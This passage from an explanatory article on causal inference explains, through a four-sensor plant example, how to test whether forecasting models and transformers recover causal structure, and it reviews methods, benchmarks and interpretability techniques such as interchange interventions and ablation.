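W = 0.8 Y + noise

X and Y still correlate at 0.8. X and Z now have a common cause, which gives them a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as before. Every correlation and partial correlation is unchanged. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the correlations fully describe simultaneous readings, so no analysis of those readings can distinguish the two plants.

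Statisticians call such causal graphs Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) states Verma and Pearl's theorem that two graphs without loops are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point to the same variable from two variables with no link between them. If X and Z both drove Y, for example, they would be uncorrelated with each other, which the data would show. The plant's three links allow eight combinations of arrows. Four of them have arrows meeting at Y. The other four, in which influence spreads outwards from X, Y, Z or W, are equivalent.

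Forcing a variable to a value cuts it off from its usual causes, which can distinguish between equivalent graphs. If an engineer forces X to 2 in the original plant, the expected value of Y becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and those of Z and W become 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. In the plant with the controller, X affects nothing, so all three expected values stay at 0. The last column of the table gives the values predicted from the correlations alone.

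| Forced to 2 | Original plant | Plant with controller | Correlations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y 1.6, Z 1.28, W 1.28 | Y 0, Z 0, W 0 | Y 1.6, Z 1.28, W 1.28 |
| Y | X 0, Z 1.6, W 1.6 | X 1.6, Z 1.6, W 1.6 | X 1.6, Z 1.6, W 1.6 |
| Z | X 0, Y 0, W 0 | X 0, Y 0, W 0 | X 1.28, Y 1.6, W 1.28 |

In the original plant, the effect of forcing X can be predicted perfectly from the correlations alone, so a model's success at predicting it is no evidence that the model uses the mechanism. Forcing Z is a much better test, because predictions based only on the correlations are wrong in both plants.

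The best experiment for identifying the plant is to force Y. The review *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) explains that intervening on one variable determines the direction of every link between it and the others. All three links involve Y, so this one experiment distinguishes all four equivalent graphs.

A model trained on simultaneous passive readings can learn which sensors have direct links, but it has no basis for learning that X drives Y. Unequal attention between X and Y doesn't reveal the direction, because in both plants the best linear prediction of X puts a weight of 0.8 on Y and the best linear prediction of Y puts a weight of 0.35 on X.

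### Assumptions that reveal direction

*Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes that observational data can distinguish equivalent causal graphs if we assume particular error distributions or kinds of function. Suppose X is always 1 or −1 and the noise in Y = 0.8 X + noise is always 0.6 or −0.6. Predicting Y from X leaves an error of size 0.6 whatever X is. Predicting X from Y leaves an error of size 0.12 when Y is 1.4 or −1.4, and 0.84 when Y is 0.2 or −0.2. The errors are therefore independent of the predictor only in the true causal direction, whereas with Gaussian noise they would be independent in both directions.

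Data from several environments can also help show which variable drives the other. If the pump setting becomes four times as variable in summer, the slope for predicting Y from X in the original plant stays at 0.8, but the slope for predicting X from Y rises from 0.8 to 1.10. The stable slope suggests that X drives Y, provided that only the pump's behaviour has changed.

Forecasting models mostly rely on time order. If the pressure responds to the pump after a minute and the sensors record every second, past pump readings improve forecasts of the pressure beyond what past pressure readings allow. Clive Granger proposed this as a test of causation, now called Granger causality. The test fails if the readings are hourly, because cause and effect then appear simultaneous. It can also fail if a hidden common cause affects the pump before it affects the pressure.

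### Reading causes from a trained model

When researchers simulate a system, they know which parts affect which and can check whether a method recovers those links. This makes simulation the easiest way to test claims that attention reveals causes.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, gave an early theoretical argument for such claims. They treated the attention map A in the deepest layer as a table of total effects, which include indirect ones such as the effect of X on Z. They then calculated the covariance of the layer's outputs as AAᵀ and used partial correlations to remove the indirect relations, which gave an equivalence class of graphs rather than a single graph. The formula assumes that the value lists are uncorrelated and equally large, which isn't true of attention sinks. Rohekar and colleagues demonstrated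 the method on sentiment classification and product recommendation, where nobody knows the true graph.

*CausalFormer* (2024) tested a purpose-built transformer on known graphs. The method traces each forecast back through the network to the inputs and combines the result with gradients, which measure how much a small change in an input alters the forecast. The F1 score combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found. The method scored 0.68 to 0.79 on graphs of three or four series and 0.69 on Lorenz-96, a simulated climate system with 10 variables. Each variable there depends on itself and three others, so reporting all 100 possible links would score 0.57. The paper compares the method only with other neural networks.

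Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* that a perfect forecaster's sensitivity to past inputs identifies the direct causes. The proof requires that all effects take time, that the model's input reaches far enough back, that no hidden variable creates a false dependence, and that effects never cancel exactly. The paper treats exact cancellation as negligible, but engineers design controllers to come close to it. A good thermostat keeps the room temperature almost constant, so the temperature barely correlates with the heating that maintains it.

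They trained ordinary transformers on simulated series and used a gradient-based method to extract links. The table compares this approach's F1 scores with those of three established methods. DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM fit linear equations, and this version of PCMCI tests partial correlations.

| Simulated system | Transformer | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, linear | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
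| 25 variables, nonlinear | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Linear, 10 hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The transformer's advantage is clearest for nonlinear systems. Its score falls in the last row because the method always selects 30 links, the three strongest candidate causes for each of ten variables. About 27 real links exist when nothing is hidden, but only about 13 remain with ten hidden variables. The transformer found all the real links in both cases, so the lower score doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that hidden variables lead it to learn false links. *Transforming Causality* (2025) uses a rule with a similar flaw. It divides each variable's gradients by the largest one and keeps those above a threshold, so even a variable without causes is assigned at least one.

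Raw attention revealed little about the links in the four-layer transformers, where it did much worse than gradients, but it was much more accurate in one-layer transformers. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) also found that the choice of layer matters in TabPFN v2, a model for tables, where attention from the target to its direct causes became a reliable signal only at layer 4. Links between the input variables could be detected only by combining all six heads in a classifier, which had to be fitted using examples of known links.

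The theorem in the paper by Wang and colleagues covers any model that predicts well enough, and a simple two-layer network did better than the transformer on two of three benchmarks based on real air-quality, traffic and medical data. The paper therefore doesn't show that transformers are special, despite its title.

### When a linear model does as well

In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) tested their own earlier finding and reached a much more negative conclusion. They had trained Mamba, a sequence model, to predict the next reading, and multiplying its input weights by its output weights seemed to give a causal graph. But a linear model did at least as well on all six simulated datasets. On a chaotic system with three variables, the linear model had an AUROC of 0.94 and Mamba had 0.52. On Lorenz-96, PCMCI scored 0.986, a simple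 Granger test on pairs 0.979, and Mamba 0.722.

They had also believed that adding data from interventions gave their method a special advantage. About 60% of this advantage came from having more data. Most of the rest disappeared when they intervened by holding variables constant, as the usual definition requires, instead of replacing them with random numbers at every step.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues used gradients, which account for the whole network, and had 50,000 to a million time points. Lade and colleagues multiplied two sets of weights, which ignores everything between them, and had at most about 1,900 time points. A forecasting model trained on enough data can reveal delayed causes if the assumptions hold. In small or nearly linear systems, classical methods usually work as well or better.

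Lade and colleagues also show that a single relation in a reference graph can change how a method ranks. Their climate data included two indices that measure the same Pacific phenomenon with opposite signs. The Granger test ranked first of six methods when they counted the relation between these indices as causal, and last when they removed it.

A simulated plant whose links should be recoverable from the data can serve as a positive control, which the study of attention in gene models lacked. Passing such a test is only modest evidence, because simulators tend to satisfy the assumptions of the methods being tested. As a compromise, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two computer-controlled devices, each with real sensors and a causal model that they checked by experiment.

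### What would happen if?

A more direct test is to have a model predict the effect of an intervention. Several forecasting models accept planned future values of one variable, such as a price or a pump setting. Users compare the forecasts for two plans and treat the difference as the effect of changing the plan.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four such models on simulated systems with a control, an outcome and a common cause of both. Raising the control by one unit raised the outcome by one unit. Each model received either a normal history, in which the common cause influenced the control, or a randomised history, in which the control varied independently of it. A model that had identified the effect would make the same prediction from both. With the common cause hidden, the predictions differed by 0.57 to 0.95 on average, close to the size of the effect.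 When the control had no effect at all, the models still predicted effects of 0.44 to 0.72 from normal histories, but none from randomised ones.

No method could have done much better with the common cause hidden. Bai therefore created pairs of systems in which the control had the same correlation with the outcome but a different effect on it. When the models also received the common cause's past and future values, the data were enough to tell the two systems apart. A regression recovered 100% of the difference between the effects, Chronos-2 recovered 75%, and another model, TiRex-2, recovered 34%.

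Bai also trained probes on Chronos-2's internal activity. The probes distinguished normal from randomised histories 96% of the time and predicted the true effect from normal histories with an R² of 0.71. As with the orbits, the probes' success didn't mean that the model's forecasts relied on the quantity being read. Simple regression statistics from the same histories predicted the effect with an R² of 0.997, so the network may only have preserved information from its input.

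The models also failed on the causal chambers. In the wind tunnel, where fans change the air pressure, they predicted only 0.2 to 0.5 times the measured effect. Further training on 3,000 simulated series with randomised controls reduced Chronos-2's gap between normal and randomised histories by about 80%, but raised its average error on ordinary forecasts by 47%. A gentler version of this training, which also included series like those in the original training data, reduced the gap by 52–61% and raised the error by only 1–3%. The resulting model still predicted too small an effect in the wind tunnel, so its success in simulation didn't carry over fully to a simple physical device.

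*Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated interventions from the start. In the paper's showcase example, two variables have a correlation of −0.49 but no causal path between them. The model predicted the result of an intervention almost exactly, while a regression was off by 0.94. But across all 157 questions about variables without a causal path, the model beat the regression only 45% of the time.

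### Benchmarks with silenced genes

Biology has the largest benchmarks with real interventions. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) compiled data from more than 200,000 cells in which researchers had silenced one gene at a time, covering 622 genes in K562 cells and 383 in RPE1 cells. Some methods received data only from untreated cells, while others also received data from cells with silenced genes. Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that didn't, and causal methods did no better than non-causal ones. Interventions do help on simulated data, and in theory they should help on real data too, by ruling out causal graphs that fit the untreated data equally well.

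Chevalley and colleagues partly blame the failure on methods that can't handle so many genes, so the experiments may still contain useful information. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* notes that practical methods developed for the benchmark later beat the theoretically founded ones. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports a further improvement from using a model to predict the results of missing silencing experiments. Adding these predictions to the real data reduced the share of real interactions among the gene pairs that the inferred network left out. The true network is unknown, so all these scores depend on measured responses and incomplete databases.

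One can also skip the network and test the predicted responses directly. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) found in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* that none of the five foundation models or two other deep networks they tested beat deliberately simple methods. *Systema* tested a simple method that predicts the average of all treated cells, whichever gene the experimenter altered. On ten datasets, it performed about as well as three established models, including scGPT.

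So a good score can reflect knowledge of how cells respond to disturbance in general. To show that a model has learned what a particular gene does, its predictions have to be more accurate than simply predicting the average response. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes it as an open question whether foundation models can do better than simple methods.

### Changing the conditions

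An engineer who can't experiment may still be able to test a model on records from before and after a repair. Suppose a model of the four-sensor plant predicts Z from W with a weight of 0.64 and has an average squared error of 0.59. Then a new valve weakens the link from Y to W from 0.8 to 0.3, while W's overall variance stays at 1. The model's error rises to 1.10, which is worse than the error of 1.00 from always predicting the average. A model that predicts Z from Y has an error of 0.36 before and after the repair.

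If a model stays accurate, it probably doesn't depend on the relation that changed. If it fails, it may have relied on that relation, or the new readings may be unlike anything in its training data. The result also depends on the kind of change. For example, if the repair had affected only the pump, both models would have kept predicting Z about as well as before, as long as the pressure stayed in its usual range.

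*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) changes the settings of simulated systems and checks which properties Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 preserve in their forecasts. Both models kept the wavelength of an oscillation at every setting. Both had trouble with some series that switch between two modes, and they tended to exaggerate how strongly each value depends on the previous one when that dependence was weak or moderate. Keeping the wavelength isn't evidence that a model uses the real mechanism, because it can continue a wave without representing what causes it, such as a spring.

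### Replacing part of the model's activity

None of these tests shows how the model reaches its answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory of causal abstraction, which compares the steps inside a network with those of a simpler causal model. The main tool is the interchange intervention, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes as running the network on one input while setting chosen internal values to what they would be for another.

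Suppose changes in the four-sensor plant take one time step to pass along each link, and a network forecasts the next reading of every sensor. The pressure Y is 1 in one recording and 2 in another. The researcher runs the network on the first recording and replaces its internal representation of Y with the one from the second. If the network uses the plant's mechanism, its forecasts for both Z and W should rise from 0.8 to 1.6. In a separate run on the first recording, the researcher replaces only the representation of Z. The forecast for W should stay at 0.8, because Z doesn't act on W. If it changes, the network is using the branch flow Z to predict the branch flow W.

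*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of such swaps in which the network and the causal model give the same output. A high score supports the claim that the network computes its forecasts in the proposed way, but it can't show that the plant works that way too. A low score may mean that the researcher looked for the pressure in the wrong part of the network.

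Researchers' freedom to choose where to look is also the method's main weakness. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so they search for a transformation that gathers it in one place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this transformation can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm. With such transformations, they reached 100% accuracy on a grammatical task using language models whose parameters were still random. Restricting the search to linear transformations avoids this problem but can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from the search itself.

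Ablation, which switches a part off, has the opposite problem and often makes important parts look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer increased its contribution to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual heads in several models, though the compensation was partial and noisy. The result also depends on the replacement value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that setting a part to zero and setting it to its average change its activity by different amounts, some of them outside the network's normal range. A small effect from one ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use that part. Swapping in values from another real recording is less likely to produce unnatural activity, but other parts can still compensate and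 hide the effect.

### A protocol for the four sensors

An engineer who wants to know whether a forecasting model has learned how the four-sensor plant works could run the following tests, starting with the easiest.

1. **Existing records.** Compute R, the partial correlations and the lagged correlations before looking at the model. Then train several copies of the model and keep one untrained. R already ranks the three real links first, so the useful check is whether S looks more like the partial correlations than like R in every trained copy.

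2. **Simulated plants.** Simulate the original plant and the one with the controller, with a delay on each link, and train the model on each. The method for extracting links should find an arrow from X to Y in the first and from Y to X in the second. This is the positive control. Then repeat the simulation with Gaussian noise and no delays. The two plants now produce identical data, so a method that still reports a direction is making it up.

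3. **The trained model.** Shuffle each sensor's attention weights among the other sensors and see whether the forecasts get worse. Then swap the internal representations of Y and Z between recordings, as described above, and repeat the swaps on the untrained copy. If replacing Z changes the forecast for W, the model relies on their correlation.

4. **Records from after a repair.** Find a period in which one link changed, such as the one from Y to W, and test the forecasts for Z without retraining. An error that stays near 0.36 suggests that the model uses the pressure. An error near 1.10 suggests that it uses the other branch.

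5. **An experiment on the plant.** Write down the model's predictions first, then force Z to 2 at randomly chosen times, so that the experiment doesn't coincide with a slow drift. The mechanism predicts an average of 0 for W, and the correlations predict 1.28. With ten independent repetitions, the average of W has a standard error of about 0.3, which is enough to tell these apart. Forcing Y to 2 then shows which way the arrows point, because X stays at 0 in the original plant and rises to 1.6 in the one with the controller. If W moves when the engineer forces Z, the diagram may lack a link. If W stays near 0 but the model predicted 1.28, the model treated a high Z as a sign of high pressure, which is correct in normal operation but wrong when someone has set the flow by hand.
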